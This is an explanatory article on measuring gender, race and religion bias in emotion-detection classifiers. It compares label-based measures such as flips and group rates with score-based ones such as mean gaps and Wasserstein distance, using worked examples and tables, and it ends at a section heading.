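# Measuring bias in emotion detection by predicted label and by predicted score

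## Emotion scores, labels and paired inputs

Emotion detection is the automatic recognition of emotions such as anger, fear, joy and sadness in text, speech or pictures of faces. In text, the emotion is usually the writer's or speaker's. People who prepare training data can't check what that person really felt, so researchers work with perceived emotion, which *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) defines as what most people would think the speaker felt. *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez, 2017) mentions uses such as finding the most frustrated customers first, following public reactions to a brand or policy, and tracking public health.

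An emotion detector shows bias when its output changes even though only the gender, race or religion of a person in the text has changed. Most detectors produce both an emotion label and the numerical scores from which they derive it, and researchers can test for bias by comparing either one. Comparing labels can lead to a different conclusion about the same system than comparing scores.

### From a sentence to a label

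Take the sentence "She made me feel angry" and a classifier with four classes: anger, fear, joy and sadness. The classifier first computes one raw number for each emotion. These raw outputs, known as logits, can be negative or larger than 1, and they need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax then turns them into scores. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define it as follows, with $z_i$ for the raw output of emotion $i$ (written here for four emotions):

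$$\text{score}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}}$$

Each raw output becomes the exponent of *e* (about 2.718), which makes every value positive. Dividing by the total makes the four scores add up to 1. Suppose the raw outputs for the sentence are 1.61, 0.69, 0 and 0.69:

| Emotion | Raw output | Exponential | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.61 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Fear | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
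| Joy | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Sadness | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The raw outputs are made up, but the scores come from *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models* (Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues, 2024), which uses them to explain how its emotion classifiers reach a decision. Softmax keeps the order of the raw outputs, and the difference between two raw outputs determines the ratio of their scores. If one raw output is 2 higher than another, its score is always about 7.4 times as large (*e* squared). In a six-class example from Jurafsky and Martin, softmax turns the two highest raw outputs, 3.2 and 1.2, into scores of 0.74 and 0.10.

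The last step, argmax, reports the emotion with the highest score and discards the rest. Here it returns anger as the label. It would return the same label for scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The margin, an input's highest score minus its second highest, is 0.30 for the scores in the table and 0.96 for this second set, but a user who receives only the label cannot tell the two cases apart.

Some detectors have no argmax step. In the main track of the SemEval-2025 competition, a text could carry several emotions or none, and systems had to label each emotion as present or absent. A system can do this by giving each emotion its own score and labeling the emotion present if the score is above a threshold.

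### Three meanings of "intensity"

The 0.50 in the table is a softmax output, not a measure of how strong the anger is. The two are easy to confuse because Kadan and colleagues call the highest softmax output the "prediction intensity score". "Intensity" also has two other meanings in the same literature, and the three quantities behave differently.

Intensity ordinarily means the strength of a feeling as people judge it, and Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez define it as the degree or amount of an emotion. People are inconsistent when asked to rate intensity directly, because one person might give 79 out of 100 where another gives 62. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez therefore used best-worst scaling. Raters saw four tweets at a time and chose the one whose author was angriest and the one whose author was least angry. Each tweet appeared in eight sets, and three people judged each set, giving 24 judgments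 per tweet. The score is the share of judgments that chose the tweet as angriest minus the share that chose it as least angry, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it measures a tweet's intensity relative to the others in the collection. A tweet chosen as angriest 12 times and least angry 3 times would get 0.50 − 0.125 = 0.375, or about 0.69 after rescaling.

Raters judge each emotion separately. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) notes that, in a later extension of these data, the same tweet can appear in the sets for several emotions. A tweet's ratings need not add up to 1, so it may rank high on both anger and sadness. The SemEval-2025 organisers also used a separate rating for each emotion, but on a coarser scale from 0 (no emotion) to 3 (high intensity).

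A second quantity is the output of a model trained to predict those ratings. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) studied systems of this type. Their developers trained them on tweets with human ratings, and each system took a tweet and one named emotion and returned a number from 0 to 1. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's slides on the study show two tweets from the task. One complains that somebody stole a photo from the writer's Tumblr page and has an anger score of 0.56. The other, about a driver who dented the writer's new car and left without giving a number, has a score of 0.83. Both writers are plainly angry, and the scores measure how angry they are. A model trained on such examples may predict badly, but a high output from it means "strong anger" on the raters' scale.

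The softmax score is a third measure, the estimated probability that a text belongs to a class. In the training set-up that Jurafsky and Martin describe, exactly one class counts as correct for each text, and the target is 1 for that class and 0 for all the others. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the score that the classifier gave to the correct class. A score of 0.5 for the correct class gives a loss of 0.69, a score of 0.9 gives 0.11, and only a score of 1 gives zero. The loss doesn't take the strength of an emotion into account, so if a mildly irritated tweet and a furious one are both labelled anger, they have the same target and training pushes both scores towards 1.

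This is the main reason why a probability of 0.9 for anger does not mean strong anger. Another is that softmax scores depend only on the differences between the raw outputs. Raw outputs of 3.3 for anger and 0 for each of the other three emotions give anger a score of 0.90. Adding 3 to all four leaves the score at 0.90. If sadness then rises from 3 to 6.3 while anger stays at 6.3, the anger score drops to 0.48. Someone who writes "I'm a bit annoyed that the bus was late" may therefore get a higher anger score than someone who is both enraged and grieving, because the first text expresses little of the other three emotions. Human raters would surely rate the second person's text as angrier.

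The difference is clearest for a text without any emotion. Raters can give "I talked to my mom yesterday" a rating near 0 for every emotion, but the scores from a four-class softmax must add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 0.25 or higher. Unless one of the classes is neutral, argmax assigns an emotion label to every sentence.

*Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users* (2020) suggests using class probability as a measure of emotional intensity where a yes-or-no label is too crude. Its model classified posts as emotional or non-emotional. It gave clear non-emotional posts a probability of 85% to 99% of being "not emotional", and difficult ones 40% to 60%. However, these posts differed in how hard they were to classify, which is only a rough stand-in for emotional strength.

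Human judgments suggest that confidence in an emotion's presence is only a rough guide to its strength. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021), in *Emotion Ratings*, had three people mark sentences as emotional or neutral, rate the strength of any emotion, and rate their confidence in having marked the sentence correctly. Strength and confidence rose together, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.64 depending on the rater. No rater gave a sentence both the highest strength and the lowest confidence, but the raters were fully confident about some weak emotions, including one in a polite remark about somebody's interesting life.

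*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) reports a test of a seven-class emotion classifier on descriptions of emotional situations that contain no emotion words. The average probability that a text was emotional at all rose with the strength of the situation, from 0.24 for neutral texts to 0.29 for moderate and 0.44 for strong ones. But on the strong texts, the classifier's top emotion was correct only 5.2% of the time, less than the 14.3% expected from random guessing. A probability can therefore carry some information about emotional strength in general and still be a poor guide to the strength of anger in particular. Some recent designs handle such questions separately, such as the sentiment system described in *Emo-Jev* (2026), which assesses whether a text expresses an evaluation, in which direction, and how strongly.

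In a bias test, a difference of 0.2 between two predicted anger ratings means that the system treats one person's anger as stronger. The same difference between two softmax probabilities means that the system gives anger a larger share of the total probability for one text than for the other, which doesn't show how strong the anger is.

### The paired test

The usual test for bias compares a system's outputs for two inputs that are the same except for the words that mark a social group, such as "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". If the system always gives the same output for the same input, any difference must come from the words that changed. Kiritchenko and Mohammad state the hypothesis behind this test, which is that a system should give equal intensity scores to two sentences that differ only in the gender or race of a person mentioned.

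The method needs no correct answers because it tests only whether two outputs agree. Kiritchenko and Mohammad could therefore use test sentences that had no human ratings. However, the method does not measure accuracy, so a useless system that returned 0.5 for every sentence would pass.

The paired test depends on the assumption that both inputs should get the same answer. This is easy to accept for the pair above, because the angry person is the speaker and the swapped word refers to somebody else. Replacing "man" with "woman" gives no reason to think the speaker is more or less angry. The assumption is harder to accept for "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated", where the swap changes the person who has the feeling. Readers may have ideas about how sons and daughters react, so if the target is perceived emotion, their ratings of the two sentences might differ. The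 paired test would still count a difference in the system's output as bias, because it sets a standard for how a system should behave, which may differ from how people would rate the sentences. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) applies a similar standard to text classifiers in general, but allows for cases where a swap rightly changes the answer.

In one pair from Kadan and colleagues, "Men know how to drive" received the label joy and "Women know how to drive" received the label fear. Neither sentence expresses much emotion, but the classifier had four classes and no neutral option, so it had to choose an emotion. The test does not require knowing whether either label is correct, because the classifier should have treated the two sentences alike. When the two inputs in a pair receive different labels, the result is called a label flip. The labels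 are enough to detect a flip, but they do not show how far the scores moved.

In the other pair, "He eventually wants to become a doctor" and "She eventually wants to become a doctor" both received the label joy, so comparing the labels shows no difference. The scores for joy were 0.700 for "he" and 0.506 for "she", a score gap of 0.194. A score gap is the difference between two paired inputs' scores for the same emotion. It is signed if it keeps the direction (here "he" minus "she" is +0.194) and absolute if it records only the size. The emotion must be the same because subtracting one sentence's highest score, such as 0.6 for fear, from the other's, such as 0.6 for joy, would give zero and hide a real difference.

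These scores are softmax probabilities, so the pair shows that joy got a smaller share of the total for "she", not that the classifier treats a woman's joy as weaker. The missing 0.194 must have gone to anger, fear and sadness taken together. For "he", those three emotions total 0.300, so joy leads by at least 0.400. For "she", they total 0.494, and if nearly all of that belonged to one emotion, joy would lead by little more than 0.012.

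A class-level measure of bias uses only the labels, and an intensity-level measure uses the scores, whichever of the three meanings of intensity they have. The driving pair shows a difference at class level, while the doctor pair shows one only at intensity level. Labels for a whole set of sentences can also be used to calculate group rates, the share of each group's inputs that receive a given label. For example, if 40 of 100 sentences about men and 30 of the 100 matching sentences about women are labeled joy, the group rates for joy are 0.40 and 0.30.

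## When a small score gap changes the label

The doctor pair kept its joy label even though the two joy scores differed by 0.194. A label can change with a gap a tenth of that size or stay the same with one more than twice as large. Argmax picks the emotion with the highest score, so whether the label changes depends on how far ahead the top emotion was and how the other scores moved.

### The flip condition

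Suppose the first sentence of a pair gets the label $j$, with a score of $s_j$ for that emotion. Swapping the group word changes each emotion's score $s_i$ by some amount $d_i$, which may be positive, negative or zero. In the second sentence, a rival emotion $k$ scores higher than $j$ if

$$s_k + d_k > s_j + d_j$$

or, after rearranging,

$$d_k - d_j > s_j - s_k$$

The right-hand side is $j$'s lead over $k$ in the first sentence. The left-hand side is how much the difference, score $k$ minus score $j$, shifts between the two sentences. If the shift exceeds the lead for another emotion $k$, the label is no longer $j$, and it becomes $k$ if $k$ also scores higher than the remaining emotions. If the shift is smaller than the lead for every other emotion, the label stays $j$.

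Here is a made-up pair in which a very small gap is enough:

| Emotion | First sentence | Second sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.34 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Fear | 0.32 | 0.34 | +0.02 |
| Sadness | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Anger | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

Joy leads fear by 0.02, with scores of 0.34 and 0.32. Joy then falls by 0.02 and fear rises by 0.02, so fear gains 0.04 on joy and the label changes from joy to fear, although no score has moved by more than 0.02. A gap of 0.011 would be enough, since it would give scores of 0.329 for joy and 0.331 for fear. When the runner-up gains exactly what the winner loses, a gap of just over half the margin changes the label.

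The probability that joy loses may also go to emotions other than fear. If it all goes to sadness, fear stays at 0.32, and joy has to lose more than the whole 0.02 margin before the label changes. The label can also change while the joy score stays the same. If joy stays at 0.34 while sadness falls from 0.20 to 0.17 and fear rises from 0.32 to 0.35, the label changes from joy to fear, but the score gap for joy is zero. A bias test that compared only the joy scores would miss this difference, so it needs the scores of both emotions to explain a flip.

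Often we know only an upper limit on how much the scores change. If no score moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the worst case is that the highest score falls by $\varepsilon$ and the second-highest rises by $\varepsilon$, which shrinks the margin by $2\varepsilon$. A margin above $2\varepsilon$ therefore rules out a flip. *FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on the robustness of large pretrained models, proves the rule in these two steps.

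*Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) gives a version of the rule for class probabilities. The label can't change if the margin is more than twice the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the scores. Since probabilities add up to 1, no single score can change by more than the total variation, so the rule based on the largest single change rules out flips at least as well, and sometimes better. In the table, the total variation and the largest single change are both 0.02. The margin is also 0.02, well below the 0.04 it would have to exceed for either rule to guarantee the label.

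### A gap of 0.508 that leaves the label alone

When the margin is below the limit, the label can change but does not have to. In the clearest example, from Kadan and colleagues, the sentence "It is always the Christian people who think their films are the best" got a joy score of 0.996, and replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" lowered the score to 0.488. Both sentences received the label joy, even though the gap of 0.508 is more than half the scale.

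Anger, fear and sadness together scored 0.004 in the "Christian" sentence and 0.512 in the "Muslim" sentence, where joy scored 0.488. If one of the three had received all 0.512, it would have replaced joy as the label. The label stayed the same, so each of the three must have scored below 0.488, and at least two of them shared the 0.512. A joy gap of 0.508 can therefore occur with or without a label change, depending on how the other three emotions split the remainder.

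The label stayed the same, although the $2\varepsilon$ rule did not guarantee this. The margin in the "Christian" sentence was at most about 0.995, slightly below 1.016, which is twice the change in joy.

An emotion with a softmax score above 0.5 always becomes the label, because the other scores add up to less than 0.5. A lower score can also be the highest, depending on how the rest is divided among the other emotions. In the study by Kadan and colleagues, one sentence got the label anger with a score of only 0.414. With four emotions, the highest score must be above 0.25 unless all four tie, so the largest gap that can leave a label unchanged is just under 0.75. With ten emotions, it is just under 0.90. There is no smallest gap that can flip a label, because the margin between the top two scores can be as close to zero as the computer's arithmetic allows. If the top scores tie exactly,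 argmax needs a rule for choosing between them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, that programs typically pick the first option in the list.

Kadan and colleagues say their two kinds of measure often disagree because the differences in scores might not be large enough to change the label. This is right if "large enough" means large relative to the margin. But an unchanged label doesn't necessarily indicate a small gap. The film pair has the same label despite having one of the largest gaps among their published examples.

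Experiments that keep the text fixed show how common this combination is. Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers on five collections of texts, one of which had emotion labels. They then ran each classifier on the same texts under different computing conditions, such as processing more texts together. The resulting score shifts are unrelated to social groups, but the flip condition applies to shifts from any cause.

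With full-precision arithmetic, changing the number of texts processed together moved the probabilities by less than 0.00001, and no label changed in 226,104 comparisons. With a number format that keeps fewer digits, the same change moved a probability by as much as 56.7 percentage points. The labels that changed were mostly those with small margins. Kasa and colleagues conclude that a score can change even when the label does not.

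Algebra guarantees that no labels flip above the limit, so finding none is not evidence for the rule. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) derives the flip condition for image classifiers and points out that it needs no assumption about the classifier. Kasa and colleagues measured how large the shifts are and how many texts have margins small enough for the shifts to change the label. In one test, they recomputed only the predictions with low margins, 22% of the total, and found all 44 of the label changes.

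The margin is therefore worth recording along with the label in a bias test. When the labels match within each pair, a comparison of labels treats a pair with margins of 0.9 and 0.9 the same as a pair with margins of 0.9 and 0.01, even though the first is far from a flip and the second is close to one.

### One threshold and all thresholds

The first example may give the impression that turning scores into labels exaggerates bias, and the film pair that it hides bias. With two classes, we can calculate exactly how the two effects balance.

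Suppose a detector reports "joy" if the joy score is above a threshold $t$, and "not joy" otherwise. (With two softmax classes, argmax is the same as a threshold of 0.5.) One sentence has a joy score of 0.52, and the sentence paired with it has 0.49. A threshold of 0.50 gives them different labels because only the first score is above it. Thresholds of 0.30 and 0.60 give them the same label because both scores are above 0.30 and below 0.60. The labels differ exactly when the threshold is between 0.49 and 0.52. That interval is 3% of the range from 0 to 1, which matches the score gap of 0.03.

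This holds for any two scores $a$ and $b$. Let $L_a(t)$ be 1 if $a$ is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and define $L_b(t)$ in the same way. Then

$$\int_0^1 \left| L_a(t) - L_b(t) \right| dt = |a - b|$$

The integrand is 1 for thresholds between the two scores and 0 everywhere else, so the integral equals the absolute gap between the scores. The gap is therefore the share of all thresholds that would give the pair different labels.

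At a threshold of 0.50, the labels differ by 1, about 33 times the score gap of 0.03. At 97% of thresholds, they don't differ. The average label difference over uniformly drawn thresholds is 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0 = 0.03, the same as the score gap. Thresholding therefore doesn't amplify gaps on average. It erases most gaps and enlarges the few that span the threshold, and the two effects cancel. The same kind of average works for whole groups, as *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) proposes and *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) shows with a matching identity.

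The identity also applies to detectors that give each emotion its own threshold, because each emotion is then a separate yes-or-no decision. Using thresholds instead of argmax can change whether a pair gets the same label, even when its scores stay the same. Under argmax, both film sentences are labeled joyful. Under a joy threshold of 0.5, the "Christian" sentence, which scores 0.996, is labeled joyful, but the "Muslim" sentence, which scores 0.488, is not. They would get different labels under 50.8% of all possible thresholds. The doctor pair, which scores 0.700 and 0.506, would get different labels at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.5.

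### Estimating how many pairs flip

A detector normally has one fixed threshold, and the number of label flips in a set of pairs depends on how many scores lie near it.

Take a large set of pairs in which the first sentence always scores 0.03 higher than the second, and a threshold of 0.50. A pair flips only if the higher score is above 0.50 and the lower one is not, so the higher score must be between 0.50 and 0.53. The share of pairs that flip is the share of first sentences with scores in that band. If the band is narrow, this share is approximately

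$$\text{flip share} \approx \text{gap} \times \text{density of scores at the threshold}$$

The density is the share of sentences with scores in a narrow band around the threshold, divided by the width of the band. For a threshold of 0.5, it is about the share of sentences with scores between 0.49 and 0.51, divided by 0.02. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a density of 1 everywhere. The table gives the result for a gap of 0.03 in every pair.

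| Density at the threshold | Sentences between 0.49 and 0.51 | Pairs that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% |

With 1,000 pairs, the same gap produces 6 flips in the first case and 150 in the last. When the density is 1, the share of pairs that flip equals the gap, as it does when thresholds are drawn uniformly. At a lower density, the labels differ less than the scores do on average, and at a higher density they differ more.

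Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, apply similar reasoning to the error in an estimated probability. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$, a yes-or-no decision can change only when the true probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. If the density of true probabilities near the threshold is bounded, the chance of a changed decision is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. This range covers both sides of the threshold because the error can go either way, whereas a score gap in a known direction affects only one side.

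If the density of scores falls steadily to zero at the threshold, the share of labels that flip is proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the flips to a quarter. If no scores lie near the threshold, small shifts change no labels. Rudoler and colleagues warn that such assumptions may fail in practice, which is a reason to measure the density rather than guess it.

The estimate has to use the gap among pairs near the threshold, which may differ from the average gap over all pairs. Softmax compresses differences between scores near 0 or 1. If the raw output for joy exceeds that for fear by 10 in one sentence and by 5 in the other, the joy scores are 0.99995 and 0.9933, a gap of less than 0.01. Near the middle, changing the raw difference by only 0.2, from +0.1 to −0.1, moves the score by 0.05. *RiVaT-Fuse* (2026), a paper on combining different kinds of input, also reports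 that softmax can suppress a large change in raw outputs when one class is far ahead, and that a change near the boundary matters more for the decision. An average over mostly confident sentences can therefore understate the gap near the threshold, where labels flip.

With three or more emotions, the score is replaced by the emotion's lead, which is its score minus the highest score among the other emotions, and the threshold is zero. In the pair where joy scored 0.34 and 0.32, its lead went from +0.02 to −0.02. The flip share for joy is roughly the typical shift in its lead times the density of leads at zero.

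Cross-entropy training pushes the scores of correct classes towards 1, which leaves fewer scores in the middle. Most of the test texts used by Kasa and colleagues had wide margins. On texts from a five-class task, where margins were narrower, the same change in scores produced more label changes. Sentences that name an emotion outright probably have wide margins ("He feels ecstatic" scored 0.976 for joy, and "She feels ecstatic" scored 0.890). Sentences with little emotional content, such as the one about knowing how to drive, may well have narrower ones. If so, a researcher can choose test sentences that produce many label changes or almost none, with the same detector and the same typical score gap.

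### Drawing a label instead of taking the highest

A program can also pick a label at random, giving each emotion a chance equal to its score. Language models often choose their next word this way. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, where each word has a piece as long as its probability. The model chooses the word whose piece the dart hits.

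If 1,000 sentences each score 0.51 for joy and 0.49 for fear, argmax labels all of them joy. Drawing each label at random according to the scores labels about 510 joy and 490 fear, which preserves the split in the scores. Aboulalaâ makes the same point about words. If a word is the right continuation in 45% of contexts, a model should write it 45% of the time, and always writing it because it is the most probable option over-represents it.

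In a paired test, argmax can either widen or remove a difference in scores. Suppose every sentence about a man has a joy score of 0.51 and every matching sentence about a woman has 0.49. Drawing labels in proportion to the scores gives joy to about 51% of the men's sentences and 49% of the women's, while argmax gives it to 100% and 0%. If the scores are instead 0.99 and 0.51, drawing gives joy to about 99% and 51%, while argmax labels every sentence joy and removes the difference of 48 percentage points.

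With two emotions, drawing a label is the same as drawing a threshold. If the joy piece runs from 0 to the joy score, the dart lands in it exactly when the score is above the dart's position, so that position is a random threshold. If both sentences in a pair use the same dart, the probability that they get different labels equals their score gap, which is the identity from before.

The two sentences in a pair must share a random number because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, the same number always selects the same option if the probabilities have not changed. If each sentence had its own random number, two identical sentences that both scored 0.51 for one label and 0.49 for another would get different labels almost half the time, and a paired test would show many flips even in an unbiased system. Tests of detectors that draw their labels at random therefore need to either reuse the random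 numbers or compare averages over many draws.

A theorem in *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) states this contrast in general form for language models that score several possible continuations and select one. Under argmax, which selects the highest-scoring option, changing the scores by just over half the top option's lead can switch the selection to another option. If the program instead draws from softmax probabilities, those probabilities change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the scores, so a tiny change in the scores changes the probabilities only slightly, even when two options are nearly tied.

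Random labels would not make a good product, because a user who submitted the same complaint twice could get "anger" once and "fear" the next time. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the 100/0 split comes from argmax, which always picks the higher score, even when the scores differ by only 0.02.

### Temperature and the size of a gap

The bound by Karmakar and colleagues also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly softmax favors the highest raw output. It divides every raw output before the exponential step:

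$$\text{score}_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The definition in the previous section is the case $T = 1$. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the top option, and higher ones spread it out. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with raw outputs of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top option's probability is 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.637 at 1 and 0.453 at 2. Temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so argmax always returns the same one. As the temperature approaches zero, the top probability approaches 1, and drawing an option at random according to the scores becomes the same as taking the highest-scoring one.

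Score gaps, however, can change greatly. Suppose a classifier with only two labels, joy and fear, scores two pairs of sentences. In pair A, the raw output for joy minus the raw output for fear is +0.1 in the first sentence and −0.1 in the second. In pair B, the differences are +4 and +2.

| Temperature | Joy scores in pair A | Gap in pair A | Joy scores in pair B | Gap in pair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
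| 10 | 0.502 and 0.498 | 0.005 | 0.599 and 0.550 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.050 | 0.982 and 0.881 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.462 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.000 |

Temperature changes the score gaps but not the labels, which differ in pair A and match in pair B at every temperature. When the temperature drops from 1 to 0.1, the gap in pair A grows from 0.050 to 0.462 and the gap in pair B disappears, so the pair with the larger gap changes from B to A. A low temperature enlarges gaps that cross the label boundary and removes the rest, much as argmax does.

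When the threshold is 0.5, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 does not change the number of flips. It makes very small gaps near 0.5 about ten times as large, but it also pushes the scores apart, so the density at 0.5 falls to a tenth of what it was and the product of gap and density stays the same. At other thresholds, the number of flips can change. If the detector requires a joy score of 0.7, neither sentence in pair A counts as joy at a temperature of 1, but the first one does at 0.1.

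Temperature matters because classifiers differ in calibration, the match between their scores and how often they are right. With a well-calibrated classifier, about 70% of the texts with a joy score of 0.7 are joyful. An overconfident one may give the same texts 0.95. Developers often correct this by choosing a new temperature after training, which leaves every argmax label unchanged. The labels from two versions of one detector can therefore match on every sentence, even though their score gaps for the same pair are 0.050 and 0.462.

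Score gaps are not directly comparable between models that are calibrated differently. A classifier with an average gap of 0.08 may be less sensitive to gender than one with a gap of 0.04 if its scores are more extreme for all texts. Calibrating both models on the same labeled texts first would remove part of the problem, but a single temperature cannot correct every difference between them.

Raw outputs are not an easy substitute. Kasa and colleagues compared two changes in computing conditions that altered the same fraction of labels in one type of classifier. Processing many texts of different lengths together moved the raw outputs several times as much on average as switching to a processor using 8-bit numbers, although the probabilities moved by similar amounts. Many of the large movements were on texts the classifier was already confident about, so they had little effect on the label.

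The problem is milder in systems trained to predict human ratings of strength, such as those that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested. Their outputs have no softmax temperature and share one scale, so a gap of 0.05 is in the same units for every system. But a system that predicts close to 0.5 for every tweet will still have small gaps, simply because its predictions vary so little.

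## The measures and the question each one answers

A bias test usually has hundreds or thousands of pairs, and researchers have to reduce the scores and labels to a few numbers. Whether a detector looks biased can depend on which numbers they choose.

Three sets of made-up sentence pairs illustrate this. Each set has ten pairs, and each pair matches a sentence about a man with one about a woman. The scores are class probabilities from a detector that labels a sentence joy if its joy score is above 0.5 and not joy otherwise.

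| Set | Number of pairs | Joy score, man | Joy score, woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| B | 10 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| C | 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| C | 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

### Average score gaps

Let $a_i$ be the joy score of the sentence about a man in pair $i$, $b_i$ the score of the matching sentence about a woman, and $n$ the number of pairs. Then

$$\text{mean signed gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i)$$

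This measure shows whether the detector gives one group higher joy scores on average. It equals the men's average score minus the women's, so you can calculate it from the two averages without knowing which sentences form a pair. It is +0.02 in set A and +0.30 in set B.

In set C the mean signed gap is zero, because five gaps of +0.10 cancel five of −0.10. A detector that ignored gender would also get zero. But set C could come from a detector that scores men higher in sentences about work and women higher in sentences about family. To check, a researcher would have to average the gaps separately for each kind of sentence.

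The mean absolute gap drops the signs before averaging:

$$\text{mean absolute gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i-b_i|$$

The mean absolute gap measures how far the joy score moves, in either direction, when the group word changes. It is 0.10 in set C, and in sets A and B it equals the mean signed gap because all the gaps there have the same sign. It doesn't show which group gets the higher scores. Ten pairs of 0.55 and 0.45 that all favor men would also have a mean absolute gap of 0.10.

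Neither average uses a threshold, so neither shows whether any labels change. This matters a great deal if people receive only labels, but it may not matter if they use the scores directly, for instance to sort complaints from most to least angry.

### Flips and group rates

Let $n_m$ be the number of pairs in which only the man's sentence gets the label joy, and $n_w$ the number in which only the woman's sentence gets it. Then

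$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{n_m+n_w}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{rate difference} = \frac{n_m-n_w}{n}$$

The rate difference for joy is the men's group rate minus the women's. A pair in which both sentences get the label adds one to each group's count, so it cancels out. Only flips, the pairs in which just one sentence gets the label, affect the difference.

The flip rate measures how often a user who sees only labels would get a different one if the person in the text belonged to the other group. It is 100% in sets A and C and zero in set B. It misses score differences that don't change the label, so it would also be zero for ten pairs scoring 0.95 and 0.501. Researchers should report the number of flips in each direction alongside the rate, because the rate is the same whether all ten flips favor men (set A) or five go each way (set C). With more than two emotions, they should also record which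 label replaces which, since a change from joy to fear differs from a change from anger to sadness.

The rate difference shows whether one group gets the label more often. It is 1 in set A, where all the men's sentences and none of the women's get the label joy. In set C every pair flips, but each group has a rate of 0.50, so the difference is 0. The size of the rate difference cannot exceed the flip rate, and the two are equal only if all flips go in the same direction.

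Researchers can also calculate a rate difference from ordinary, unpaired texts, such as all posts about men and all posts about women, but the result may only reflect differences in what people wrote about each group.

The demographic parity ratio is the lower group rate divided by the higher one, so it measures the same disparity in relative terms. Group rates of 0.90 and 0.80 differ by 0.10, as do rates of 0.20 and 0.10, but the ratio is 0.89 for the first pair and 0.50 for the second. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) list the choice between difference and ratio as part of what they call the threshold problem, meaning that a developer cannot determine from the mathematics alone how much disparity is too much.

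The ratio also depends on which label the researcher counts. Suppose 2% of sentences about men and 1% of sentences about women get the label joy. The ratio for joy is 0.50, which looks like severe bias. The rates for "not joy" are 98% and 99%, so the ratio is 0.99, which looks like almost none. In hiring, the obvious outcome to count is being selected, but emotion detection has no obvious label to count. A detector with four emotions has four ratios, and the rarest emotion may well have the lowest. If neither group ever gets a label, the ratio for that label is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

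### The distance between two sets of scores

The Wasserstein-1 distance compares all the scores of one group with all the scores of the other. Imagine each group's scores as a heap of sand spread along a line from 0 to 1. The distance is the least work that would turn one heap into the other, where work means the amount of sand times how far it moves. For two groups of equal size, the calculation is simple: sort each group's scores from lowest to highest, match them by position and average the absolute differences:

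$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|a_{(i)}-b_{(i)}\right|$$

Here $a_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest score among the men's sentences and $b_{(i)}$ the $i$-th lowest among the women's. The measure shows whether the detector distributes its scores the same way for both groups, and it can detect differences that don't appear in the averages. If two sentences about men score 0.3 and 0.7 and two about women both score 0.5, the averages are the same but the distance is 0.2.

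But sorting discards the pairing. In set C, each group has five scores of 0.45 and five of 0.55, so the sorted lists are identical and the Wasserstein distance is zero. It also doesn't show which group scores higher.

| Measure | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed gap | +0.02 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Flip rate | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Flips favoring men / women | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
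| Group rates, men / women | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Rate difference | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate ratio | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0 |

The detector in set B is 15 times as biased as the one in set A when bias is measured by scores. But measured by labels, set A shows the maximum possible bias and set B shows none. Set C shows bias only on the mean absolute gap and the flip rate, the two measures that compare results within each pair and ignore the direction of the difference.

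### Why the Wasserstein distance is an average over thresholds

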